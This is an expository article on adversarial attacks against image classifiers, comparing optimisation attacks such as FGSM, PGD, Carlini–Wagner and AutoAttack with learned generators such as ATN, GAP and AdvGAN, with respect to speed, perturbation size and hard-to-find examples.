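# Learned and optimisation-based adversarial attacks: speed, perturbation size and hard-to-find adversarial examples

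## What the attacker searches for, and what makes it hard to find

An adversarial example is an input altered, within set limits, to make a neural network give a wrong answer. The best-known examples are photographs. A network correctly labels a picture of a bus, but labels it an ostrich after an attacker adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and produced such pictures for every network they studied. Researchers now use attacks to measure how robust a network is, and for adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples so that it resists them.

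There are two broad ways to search for these patterns. An optimisation attack runs a fixed search procedure from scratch on each input. A learned attacker has its own parameters, which its designers train on many earlier attack problems. Jaeckle and Kumar (2021) argued in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Graph Neural Networks* that optimisation attacks ignore the structure of the problem and the data, and that purely learned attackers often fail where adversarial examples are hard to find. Whether they were right depends a good deal on what "hard to find" means.

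### Perturbations, norms and the budget

The original input is x, and the perturbation δ is the change the attacker adds to it. Image values usually run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), and x + δ has to stay in that range. The size of δ is its norm, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three norms in common use. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ. The ℓ0 norm counts how many values changed (Carlini and Wagner count whole pixels, so a pixel whose red, green and blue values all change counts once). They add that no measure matches human perception perfectly.

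The budget, ε, is the largest norm the attacker may use. In work on small colour images, it is usually 8/255 in ℓ∞. The fraction reflects how computers store pictures. An ordinary image file gives each colour value 8 bits, which allows 256 brightness levels. As Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, it discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets the attacker move every colour value up or down by up to eight levels. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs, has 3,072 such values. If all of them move by the full eight levels, the ℓ2 norm is about 1.74 and the ℓ0 norm is 3,072, the highest possible. Results in ℓ∞ and ℓ0 are therefore not directly comparable, because a perturbation that is small in ℓ∞ can be as large as possible in ℓ0.

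### The margin, the target and the attacker's access

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. The margin is the score for the correct class minus the score for a wrong one, and the attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong class in advance. In an untargeted attack, any wrong class will do, so the margin is measured against the highest-scoring wrong class. Some targets are harder to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner reported results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest.

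The difficulty of the search also depends on the attacker's access to the target network. A white-box attack uses the target's own gradients, which show which way to change each input value to lower the margin. In a transfer attack, the attacker doesn't have these gradients, and instead builds the perturbation on substitute models, called surrogates, and then tries it on the target. The perturbation may push the surrogate's margin below zero while the target's stays positive. Szegedy and colleagues measured this on handwritten digits. Perturbations that fooled one small network every time caused errors in only 6.6% of cases on a somewhat wider network of the same type. Perturbations built on the wider network caused errors on the smaller one in 20.3% of cases.

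### Two forms of the problem

With m for the margin, the attacker can pose the search in two ways:

- Fixed budget: minimise m(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
- Minimum norm: minimise ‖δ‖ over all δ with m(x + δ) < 0.

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) calls fixed-budget attacks maximum-confidence attacks, since they look for the most confident mistake within a given distance. A minimum-norm attack looks for the nearest mistake, whatever its confidence. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, treat both as parts of one problem with competing objectives, because a more confident mistake generally requires a larger perturbation.

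The solution to the minimum-norm problem is the minimal perturbation, whose size we write as ε*. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) defines a network's robustness at an input as ε*. Knowing ε* also settles the fixed-budget problem in principle, because an adversarial example exists within the budget ε whenever ε exceeds ε*. An attacker with a good fixed-budget method can estimate ε* by shrinking the budget after each success and enlarging it after each failure. Real attacks are imperfect, so the smallest norm an attack finds is only an upper bound on ε*. Lower bounds require a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget.

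### Solving each problem afresh, or training once

Attack problems resemble one another, which suggests that work on some can be reused for others. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives the general scheme. A family of problems has the form y*(x) = argmin f(y; x), where x describes the problem and y is the solution. For an attack, x holds the image, its label and the network, y is the perturbation and f is the margin. The conventional approach runs a solver for each new x. The amortised approach trains one function ŷ_θ, choosing its parameters θ to make f(ŷ_θ(x); x) low on average over many training problems. The search happens during this training, and each new problem then only requires evaluating ŷ_θ.

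In one of Amos's examples, from statistical inference, a trained network solved a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while a standard optimiser needed about eight seconds to reach the same quality. The drawback is the amortisation gap, the loss in quality from using a shared function instead of solving each problem separately. Amos says the approach tends to work when the solution has hundreds or thousands of numbers and changes smoothly from one problem to the next. Attacks on images can fail to meet both conditions. A 224 × 224 colour picture has about 150,000 values, and nothing guarantees that similar pictures have similar best perturbations. However, a white-box attacker can check any answer by running the target once and looking at the sign of the margin. When answers can be checked this quickly, Amos suggests sending the failures to a conventional solver.

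Attacks range from fully learned generators to pure search, and some learn only part of the search. A one-pass generator produces its answer in a single forward pass. One example is Tricker, from *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (Awad, Elhady and colleagues, 2026), which redraws AI-generated pictures so that detectors classify them as real photographs. A learned update rule is a trained function that proposes each next step of an iterative search. Jaeckle and Kumar's AdvGNN uses such a rule, along with the target's gradient. A learned warm start supplies only the starting point, and an ordinary gradient attack does the rest. SPARK, from *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026), is mainly used this way, although it refines its guess in a short loop and can also serve as an attack by itself. Pure search methods, such as projected gradient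 descent (PGD), learn nothing from one input to the next.

### A small example: rare but easy

Take a linear classifier with two inputs, weights (3, −1) and a margin of 0.4 at the original input. After a perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) the margin is

m = 0.4 + 3δ₁ − δ₂.

Under an ℓ∞ budget each of the two changes may lie anywhere between −ε and ε, so the permitted perturbations fill a square. The margin is lowest at the corner δ₁ = −ε, δ₂ = ε, where it equals 0.4 − 4ε. It reaches zero at ε* = 0.4/4 = 0.1. The 4 is the sum of the absolute weights, and the same division gives ε* in ℓ∞ for any linear classifier. (In ℓ2 the divisor is the Euclidean length of the weights, √10, and ε* is about 0.126.)

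When ε is 0.101, one per cent above the minimum, the adversarial perturbations form a triangle with legs of about 0.0013 and 0.004 in that one corner of a square of side 0.202. The triangle covers about 0.0065% of the square, so an attacker who samples at random needs about 15,000 tries on average.

An attacker with the gradient needs only one attempt. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every input value by the full budget in whichever direction lowers the margin. Here it reaches the point (−0.101, 0.101), where the margin is −0.004. For a linear classifier, this single step is the best possible move within the budget. Its advantage over sampling grows quickly with the number of inputs. With ten inputs of equal weight and a budget again one per cent above ε*, only about 2 parts in 10²⁰ of the permitted region are adversarial, yet the signed step still succeeds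 at once. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that the effects of random changes tend to cancel, while changes that all follow the gradient's signs add up.

Trained networks show the same pattern. On one of the digit classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues, adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel caused an error on every image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of images. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) used far more random samples on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. A violating input existed for 172 of the 500 properties they tested. Ten billion random samples per property found no violation for 8 of those 172. Their method found a violation for all 172, typically in about three seconds, compared with three minutes for random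 sampling. Without using gradients, it scored how close each sample was to a violation, kept the closest tenth, copied them, shifted the copies at random and repeated.

Adversarial examples that are rare by volume are therefore not necessarily hard for a gradient attack to find. Theory only partly explains why gradients work so well. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) notes that geometric arguments explain why adversarial examples are everywhere, but not why a gradient step finds them so easily. It proves that such a step does find them in fully connected networks with random weights. The proof does not cover trained networks, including those trained to resist attack.

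### Four meanings of "hard to find"

A budget barely above ε* leaves a tiny adversarial region, as in the example. Jaeckle and Kumar used this to build their test set by searching for the smallest budget at which an attack still worked on each image and setting the limit there. When they added 0.001 to every budget, all the attacks they compared succeeded faster and more often. In the two-input example, raising the budget by the same amount, from 0.101 to 0.102, makes the triangle's share of the square about four times larger. A narrow region is not necessarily hard for a gradient attack to find when the margin is linear, but it leaves little room for error. A generator whose guess for δ₁ is off by 0.0014 misses the triangle.

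Local optima are a separate obstacle. Suppose a network has one input, a perturbation budget of 0.1 and a margin of 0.4 + 3δ up to δ = 0.02, after which the margin falls steeply, crosses zero at 0.06 and stays negative. A fifth of the permitted interval is adversarial, so random guessing succeeds in about five tries on average. A gradient attack that starts at δ = 0 moves away from the adversarial region to δ = −0.1 and stays there, with a margin of 0.1. This is the reverse of the linear example, because the adversarial region is common by volume but the gradient doesn't lead to it from that start. Random restarts would solve this one-dimensional case, but an image has thousands of dimensions and may have a great many local optima.

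Attacks that follow gradients can also miss adversarial examples that exist. If a network passes its scores through a fine staircase function, its decisions hardly change, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack has nothing to follow. Xu and colleagues class defences that hide or distort gradients as gradient masking. A well-known case is defensive distillation, a retraining method that cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then designed attacks that succeeded on 100% of the images they tried, which showed that the defence had made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them.

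Finally, failures may be rare across the population of inputs. If a system fails badly on one input in a million, a test set of a thousand inputs will probably contain no failures. The attacker then has to find the right x before considering δ. Webb and colleagues measure this rarity directly, as the probability of failure under a chosen distribution of inputs. They concede that against a deliberate adversary, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are.

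These difficulties can occur separately or together, and an attacker that handles one may fail on another. For example, evidence about narrow budgets does not establish whether learning helps against masked gradients.

### Why success, time and norm belong together

The success rate is the share of attempted inputs on which an attack finds an adversarial example within the budget. It means little unless the budget is known, because almost any attack succeeds with a generous one. Even at a fixed budget, it can hide differences between attacks because, as Jaeckle and Kumar observe, many test images have no adversarial example within the budget, and on many others every method succeeds immediately. Definitions also vary. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) describes a "fooling rate" that counts the images on which the network's prediction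 changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct.

Cinà and colleagues show that an attack can be fast and succeed on nearly every image, yet use larger perturbations than necessary. They allowed each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image and scored its "optimality", a measure of how close its perturbations came to the smallest that any tested attack had found. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, with no cap on the perturbation, the fast gradient sign method succeeded on 97.6% of images in 7.9 seconds of running time. The targeted version of APGD, a much more careful gradient attack, succeeded on 100% in 626.1 seconds. The fast gradient sign method produced larger perturbations, however, so its optimality was 62.9%, compared with 97.6% for APGD.

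A curve gives more information than a single figure. In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) favour reporting robustness across a range of perturbation budgets, and Jaeckle and Kumar plot success against running time. For a learned attacker, running time includes both training and the time to attack each new input. The time per input can look negligible even when training takes a long time, so an attacker may reasonably choose a different method for three images than for three million.

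## Gradient attacks that start afresh on every input: PGD, momentum, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack

The common fixed-budget attacks all compute the gradient of a loss with respect to the input, then move the input in a direction that raises the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, J = −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. With two classes, J rises exactly when the margin falls, so the attacker can optimise either, but with more classes a change to the input can raise or lower both at once.

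### One signed step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needed only one step in the linear example, has the formula:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x))

This step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, which it treats as roughly linear around x. Goodfellow and colleagues calculate that it changes a linear score by εwn, where n is the number of inputs and w is the average size of their weights. With 3,072 inputs and an average weight of 0.01, a budget ε of 8/255 shifts the score by almost 1. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.25, the step produced error rates of 99.9% in a shallow classifier and 89.4% in a deeper one.

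Deep networks are less linear than this argument suggests. Many consist of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged, so the network is linear only in pieces. According to *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different pieces, and the network is markedly less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one, so a full-sized step can overshoot. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) found that FGSM's white-box success rate fell when they made the budget large.

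### Many small steps: PGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient after every small step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ)) )

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. In ℓ∞, Π clips each value to within ε of the original and to the range from 0 to 1. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) began the search at a random point within the budget and, for stronger attacks, repeated it from several such points.

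Take a picture with just two brightness values, and count changes in levels out of 255. The budget is 8 levels and the step is 2, as in Mądry and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10. Suppose the margin is

m = 5 + 0.1δ₁δ₂ + 0.01(δ₁ + δ₂),

so that its gradient is (0.1δ₂ + 0.01, 0.1δ₁ + 0.01). The random start is (7, −3), where the margin is 2.94.

- Step 1: the gradient is (−0.29, 0.71). To lower the margin, PGD raises δ₁ by 2 and lowers δ₂ by 2, which gives (9, −5). The first value exceeds the budget, so the projection brings it back to 8. At (8, −5) the margin is 1.03.
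- Step 2: the gradient is (−0.49, 0.81), so the signs are unchanged. The step leads to (10, −7) and the projection to (8, −7). The margin there is −0.59, and the attack has succeeded.

FGSM fails on this picture. The gradient at the original input is (0.01, 0.01), so FGSM jumps to (−8, −8), where the margin rises to 11.24. PGD also fails if it starts from the original input. It steps to (−2, −2), where the gradient points the other way, then steps back to (0, 0), and alternates between these two points forever. Tao, Long and colleagues note in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) that signed steps can fail to converge even on simple convex problems.

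Mądry and colleagues measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under attack. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, an ordinary network's robust accuracy was 32.7% under FGSM and 3.5% under 20 steps of PGD. The gap was much wider for a network trained on FGSM examples, which scored 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. A network trained on PGD examples scored 45.8% under PGD. Restarts helped the attack less. On digits with a budget of 0.3, going from one start to 20 lowered a PGD-trained network's robust accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4% and took 20 times the computation.

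Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different local maxima of the loss, but the loss values were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher maxima. They accepted that isolated, much higher maxima might exist, but argued that these would be hard for gradient methods to reach.

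### Momentum and transfer

MI-FGSM, the attack of Dong and colleagues, follows a running total of past gradients instead of the latest one:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇J(xₜ) / ‖∇J(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Dividing by the sum of absolute values stops one large gradient from dominating the total. The decay factor μ sets how much of the previous total to keep at each step, and μ = 1, which worked best, keeps all of it. With T steps of size ε/T, the perturbation cannot exceed the budget ε.

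Dong and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten steps. Against Inception v3, the network whose gradients they used, FGSM succeeded on 72.3% of images, and the iterative attack succeeded on 100% with or without momentum. On a related network, Inception v4, the same perturbations succeeded on 28.2% of images for FGSM, 22.8% for plain iteration and 48.8% for iteration with momentum (MI-FGSM). They argue that plain iteration settles into local maxima specific to the surrogate, while momentum keeps the direction steadier and carries the search past them. Averaging the scores of three surrogates raised MI-FGSM's transfer success on Inception v3 to 87.9%. Adversarially trained networks were harder to fool. Even with six surrogates, the best success rate against them was 40.3%.

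Only a different starting point would help the stuck attack in the two-value example. Momentum would not, because the attack's gradients all lie along the same diagonal, and so does their sum.

### Carlini–Wagner: trading a penalty against the norm

The Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack addresses the minimum-norm problem. It has no budget and instead minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ).

The penalty f measures how far the target class's score falls below the highest other score. *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (2018) gives the full form as f = max(highest other score − target score, −κ), where a positive κ makes the attack continue until the target class leads by κ. The attack also writes the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w, which keeps every brightness value between 0 and 1 without projection.

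The constant c sets the weight of the penalty relative to the norm. Suppose the input is a single number and f = max(0.4 − 4δ, 0). For small c the minimum lies at δ = 2c. When c is 0.02, δ is 0.04 and f is still 0.24, so the attack fails. Once c reaches 0.05, the minimum lies at δ = 0.1, the smallest perturbation that succeeds. On a real network, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but became less effective. The right value differs between images, so they chose it by binary search. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes the aim as finding the smallest c whose minimiser succeeds. Each trial value requires another optimisation, which makes the attack slow.

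### AutoAttack: several attacks in sequence

PGD requires the attacker to choose a step size and a loss, and a poor choice makes a network look more robust than it is. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to remove these choices. It runs four attacks in sequence with fixed settings, trying each one only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

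AutoAttack's main component is Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD with momentum and a changing step size. APGD starts with large steps. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far if too few recent steps have raised the loss. AutoAttack runs APGD with two losses because cross-entropy can saturate. With two classes, the gradient of cross-entropy is the gradient of the margin m multiplied by −1/(1 + eᵐ). At a margin of 20, the multiplier's magnitude is about two billionths. At 110, it rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, which leaves the sign step with no direction. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant can cause this without changing its decisions.

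The second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), avoids the problem by dividing the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so rescaling the scores has no effect. The targeted form of APGD tries several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. AutoAttack's third attack, FAB, looks for the nearest point where the network's decision changes. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches and keeps a change only when the loss improves. It uses no gradients, so masked gradients do not affect it, but it usually needs many more tries.

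### What these attacks ignore

Jaeckle and Kumar criticise optimisation attacks for ignoring structure in two ways. First, the step rule is the same for every network. PGD takes the sign of the gradient, multiplies by α and clips. Second, the attacks don't learn from earlier images. Even after attacking 10,000 images, PGD starts the next one from a random point. APGD adapts its step size to the current image, but returns to its original settings for the next.

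One reply to the first part is that the gradient itself reflects much of the network's structure. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of matrices, one for each layer. In a ReLU network, these matrices contain the weights and depend on which units are active at the current input. Changing any active part of the network can therefore change the step, even though the rule for using the gradient stays the same.

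However, the gradient describes only the linear piece that contains the current input, not what happens when further changes switch other units on or off. In the two-value example, the gradient at the original input does not reveal the adversarial corners at (8, −8) and (−8, 8). The reply also does not address the second part of the complaint, because a gradient computed for one image contains no information about earlier attacks.

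### A case of overestimated robustness

Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, searched a network's linear pieces for small adversarial perturbations. Inside one piece, finding the smallest ℓ2 perturbation is a convex problem that a standard method can solve. A network has far too many pieces to check them all, so the attack samples them. It starts with a training image from another class and finds where the straight line to the target image crosses the decision boundary. It then repeatedly picks a random point near the best adversarial example so far, solves the problem in that point's piece, and keeps the solution if its perturbation is smaller.

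One of their targets was a digit classifier from a public challenge set by Mądry's group, who had trained it to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. Croce and colleagues tested it in ℓ2 on 500 images. The table shows the robust accuracy that each attack left:

| ℓ2 budget | PGD, one start | PGD, 10,000 starts | Carlini–Wagner, 100,000 iterations | Region search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 92.4% | 87.8% | 88.8% | 73.6% |
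| 1.5 | 88.6% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 81.2% | 53.6% | 64.4% | 3.2% |
| 3.0 | 65.8% | 6.4% | 46.8% | 0.0% |

At a budget of 2.0, an evaluator using only the best standard attack would have judged the network robust on more than half the images, although nearly all of them had adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues had reported good accuracy in ℓ2 at budgets as large as 4.5. The missed examples show that thousands of restarts can all fail to find an adversarial example that exists, but they do not refute Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about gradient attacks in ℓ∞.

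The network's first layer may explain the failures. Mądry and colleagues inspected their challenge networks and found that this layer had learned to act as a set of thresholds. A small change to a pixel well below a threshold has no effect on the later layers, so the pixel's gradient is zero, but a large enough change would cross the threshold. Training would then have masked the gradients without any defender having designed this, though neither group tested whether it caused the failures.

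Region search took 150 hours on one graphics processor to attack 500 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 55 hours for Carlini–Wagner and 18 hours per perturbation budget for PGD with 10,000 starts. It also had no general advantage on CIFAR-10. Averaged over three networks and several budgets, Carlini–Wagner came within 0.4 percentage points of the best attack and region search within 0.6. An attack's success on one kind of network is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

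### Many attacks at equal computation

AttackBench, the benchmark of Cinà and colleagues, tests 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks under the limit of 2,000 passes per image. On CIFAR-10, targeted APGD led in ℓ∞, DDN led in ℓ2 with an optimality of 92.9%, and σ-zero led in ℓ0 with 98.4%. With no cap on the perturbation, DDN and σ-zero took 278 and 292 seconds to succeed on every image, less than half of APGD's time. Plain PGD in ℓ∞ did so in 282 seconds, but with somewhat larger perturbations than APGD. None of the first-placed attacks used a fixed step size.

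The ℓ∞ version of Carlini–Wagner did badly, with 86.2% success and 62.5% optimality after 2,314 seconds. The limit on passes put the attack at a disadvantage, because most implementations use 10,000 steps by default and repeat the search for several values of c.

Implementation details sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. On ImageNet in ℓ∞, one library's version of APGD scored 97% for optimality, against 39.1% for the original code. Cinà and colleagues observed that the library version used the DLR loss and the original used cross-entropy. In ℓ1, which measures the sum of all the changes, another library's APGD scored 26% on CIFAR-10, against 90.9% for the original. It used five random starts instead of one, so it ran out of passes before it could try smaller perturbation budgets. Extra restarts helped Mądry and colleagues, but they can hurt when computation is limited. A learned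 attacker that beats "APGD" may have beaten only a weak version of it.

### Changing the objective: Sequential Difference Maximization

In *Sequential Difference Maximization*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) show why a high cross-entropy loss does not guarantee a successful attack. They made two altered versions of one CIFAR-10 image, both with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The first attack failed with a loss of 1.196, because the correct class still had a probability of 30.25% and the nearest wrong class had 20.24%. The second succeeded with a lower loss, 1.057, because a wrong class had 57.45% and the correct class had 34.74%. In the first version, the probability taken from the correct class had spread over many wrong classes, so none of them became more probable than the correct class.

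The SDM attack works in stages. The first stage lowers the probability of the correct class. Each later stage raises the probability of the leading wrong class and lowers that of another class, starting with the second most probable, then the third, and so on. Every stage starts where the previous one ended, and the cycle can repeat.

Liu and colleagues gave each attack 1,000 steps against adversarially trained networks. One of these, trained with TRADES, misclassified 17.89% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. With a budget of 8/255, PGD raised the error rate to 49.15%, APGD with the DLR loss to 52.86% and SDM to 53.30%. Among images the network originally classified correctly, the three attacks succeeded on about 38.1%, 42.6% and 43.1%. AutoAttack with its default settings reached an error rate of 53.02%. In ℓ2 with a budget of 1.0, SDM reached 64.05% and AutoAttack 63.30%, although AutoAttack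 was slightly ahead on another network.

SDM substantially outperforms plain PGD, but it beats AutoAttack by less than one percentage point. Replacing APGD with SDM inside AutoAttack raised the ℓ∞ error rate further, to 53.81%, so SDM and the standard AutoAttack each missed some adversarial examples that the combination found.

### Gradient proposals, loss decisions

Under an ℓ0 limit, the attacker may change only k pixels but can give each any colour. These changes can be large, whereas the gradient predicts only the effect of small ones. The usual test, sparse-AutoAttack, combines Sparse PGD with Sparse-RS. Sparse PGD follows the gradient and accepts every step, even one that makes the attack worse. Sparse-RS picks pixels and colours at random and keeps a change only if it improves the attack's loss.

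*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) combines the two in an attack called GRS. At each step GRS proposes dropping some of its k pixels and adding others, chosen at random but with gradient estimates making promising swaps more likely. It sets each new pixel to the extreme colour indicated by the gradient's sign, runs the network on the result and keeps the swap only if the margin falls. After a rejection, it avoids retrying the same pixels until it has accepted a different swap or is running short of untried pixels.

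A calculation in the paper shows how much the acceptance rule can matter. Suppose 50 of a picture's 1,024 pixels are useful, and the attack may change 20 pixels, ten of which must be useful for it to succeed. If the gradient gives no information about which pixels are useful, a search that accepts every step has at most about a 1 in 70 million chance of succeeding at each step. A random search that keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps on average.

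Tests on real networks support this. In one CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained against sparse PGD, the pixels that the gradients ranked highest tended to be worse choices. When attacks could change up to 20 pixels, the network's robust accuracy was 80.5% under the better version of sparse PGD, 61.4% under Sparse-RS, 61.3% under the full ensemble and 58.0% under GRS. When GRS accepted every proposal, robust accuracy rose to 87.2%.

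The 18 main settings used 5 to 20 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet. GRS beat the ensemble or came within one percentage point of it in 17 of them, and was significantly stronger in eight. GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The ensemble's three members took 527 to 699 seconds when each ran on every image, although the ensemble normally skips images that an earlier member has broken. If computation is counted in forward passes, with a backward pass equal to two, GRS needs three units per image and the ensemble up to seven. GRS was clearly weaker on one network, where it left 6.4% of images unbroken, the ensemble left 4.7%, and the two together left 3.9%.

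## Generators that answer in one pass, and why they miss small targets

Optimisation attacks run a full search for every image. PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts takes 5,000 forward and 5,000 backward passes per image. Between 2017 and 2019, several groups tried to avoid this by training a second network, a generator, to produce an adversarial example in a single forward pass. They reported high success rates, mostly against undefended networks. Jaeckle and Kumar later objected that such generators fail where adversarial examples are hard to find, and the theory of amortised optimisation gives several reasons to expect this.

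### A price on the change: Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a generator g to turn a picture x into an altered picture g(x) that a target network f assigns to a chosen wrong class. Training such a generator, or ATN, means minimising the following sum over many pictures:

β · L_X(g(x), x) + L_Y(f(g(x)), f(x))

L_X measures the Euclidean distance between the original and altered pictures. L_Y measures how far the target network's probabilities for the altered picture are from a list of desired ones. Baluja and Fischer built that list by taking the probabilities for the original picture, raising the target class to 1.5 times the highest value, and rescaling everything to sum to 1. Suppose the network gives a handwritten 3 probabilities of 0.80 for 3, 0.15 for 8 and 0.05 for 7, and the attacker wants it classified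 as a 7. The desired probabilities are then about 0.56 for 7, 0.37 for 3 and 0.07 for 8. The other classes keep their order, which encourages small changes to the picture. Training needs no labels, but each target class needs its own ATN.

This method sets no fixed limit on the size of the change. The constant β only controls how heavily the change is penalised, and the success rate depends heavily on its value. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, one type of ATN succeeded on 69.1% of images with β at 0.010, 84.1% at 0.005 and 95.9% at 0.001. As β fell, the altered digits looked less like the originals. At the highest β, Baluja and Fischer found no 0 that their ATN could turn into a 1.

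They also attacked Inception ResNet v2, a strong ImageNet classifier of the time, with 20 ATNs aimed at four classes. The ATNs that rebuilt the whole picture succeeded on between 56.6% and 92.1% of 1,000 test images. Others produced only a perturbation to add to the picture. Two of these, aimed at "volcano", succeeded on 0.2% and 0.0% of images, although the same designs reached between 43.2% and 85.6% on the other three classes. The perturbations were mostly independent of the input picture. One network aimed at "soccer ball" added nearly the same ghostly ball to every picture.

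Training the ATN took hours, while training the classifier took weeks. Baluja and Fischer argue that an ATN no larger than its target is faster than even FGSM, because it needs no backward pass.

### A hard limit: Generative Adversarial Perturbations

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced the price with a fixed budget. Their generator, GAP, takes a picture and outputs a perturbation g(x), which the method then shrinks if it is too large:

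δ = g(x) · min(1, ε / ‖g(x)‖)

The norm can be ℓ2 or ℓ∞. The method adds δ to the picture and clips the result to the valid brightness range. Training either minimises −log H, where H is the target network's cross-entropy on the correct class, or pushes the prediction towards the class to which the network originally gave the lowest probability.

With a budget in the formula, Poursaeed and colleagues could report how the fooling rate, the share of images on which the prediction changed, depended on it. They used all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and three classifiers:

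| Target network | 7 levels | 10 levels | 13 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 66.9% | 80.8% | 88.5% |
| VGG19 | 68.4% | 84.1% | 90.7% |
| Inception v3 | 85.3% | 98.3% | 99.5% |

Generating a perturbation for Inception v3 took 0.28 milliseconds on average. For a target network that labels every pixel of a 1,024 × 512 street scene, it took 133 or 336 milliseconds, depending on the generator's design.

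Poursaeed and colleagues also trained generators to produce a single perturbation for all pictures. Against VGG16, with a budget of 10 levels, this shared perturbation had a fooling rate of 83.7%, compared with 80.8% for the generator that adapted to each picture. A function that adapts to each picture could match the shared perturbation by returning it every time, so at least 2.9 percentage points of the adaptive generator's failures on VGG16 came from the generator or its training, not from a lack of adversarial examples. On VGG19 and Inception v3, the adaptive generator did better than the shared perturbation.

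### A second network as critic: AdvGAN

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other. One generates pictures, and the other, the discriminator, tries to distinguish them from real ones. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, applied this idea to attacks. Their generator, AdvGAN, takes a picture and outputs a perturbation, and its training loss has three terms:

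L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

L_adv is the Carlini–Wagner penalty, which falls to zero once the target class has the highest score. L_GAN rewards altered pictures that the discriminator cannot distinguish from real ones. L_hinge is max(0, ‖g(x)‖₂ − c), which penalises the perturbation g(x) only when its ℓ2 norm exceeds a chosen value c. This is a soft limit, so Xiao and colleagues also held every attack in their comparisons to an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on digits and 8 levels on CIFAR-10.

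On digits, AdvGAN with all three loss terms succeeded on 98.3% of images, compared with 91.1% without the discriminator. A simpler loss, similar to Baluja and Fischer's, gave 86.2%. Poursaeed and colleagues, however, found that a discriminator made their shared perturbations worse. On CIFAR-10, AdvGAN succeeded on 99.3% of images against one network. On 100 ImageNet-style images, each with a random target class, it succeeded every time against Inception v3 with no value changed by more than 0.01, or about 2.5 levels out of 255 if brightness runs from 0 to 1.

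GAP missed 14.7% of pictures at a budget of 7 levels, and in most of those cases the generator probably failed to find an adversarial example that existed. No attack could succeed on a picture that has no adversarial example within 7 levels, but such pictures are likely to be rare if Inception v3 has adversarial examples within about 2.5 levels on all of 100 pictures, even for random targets.

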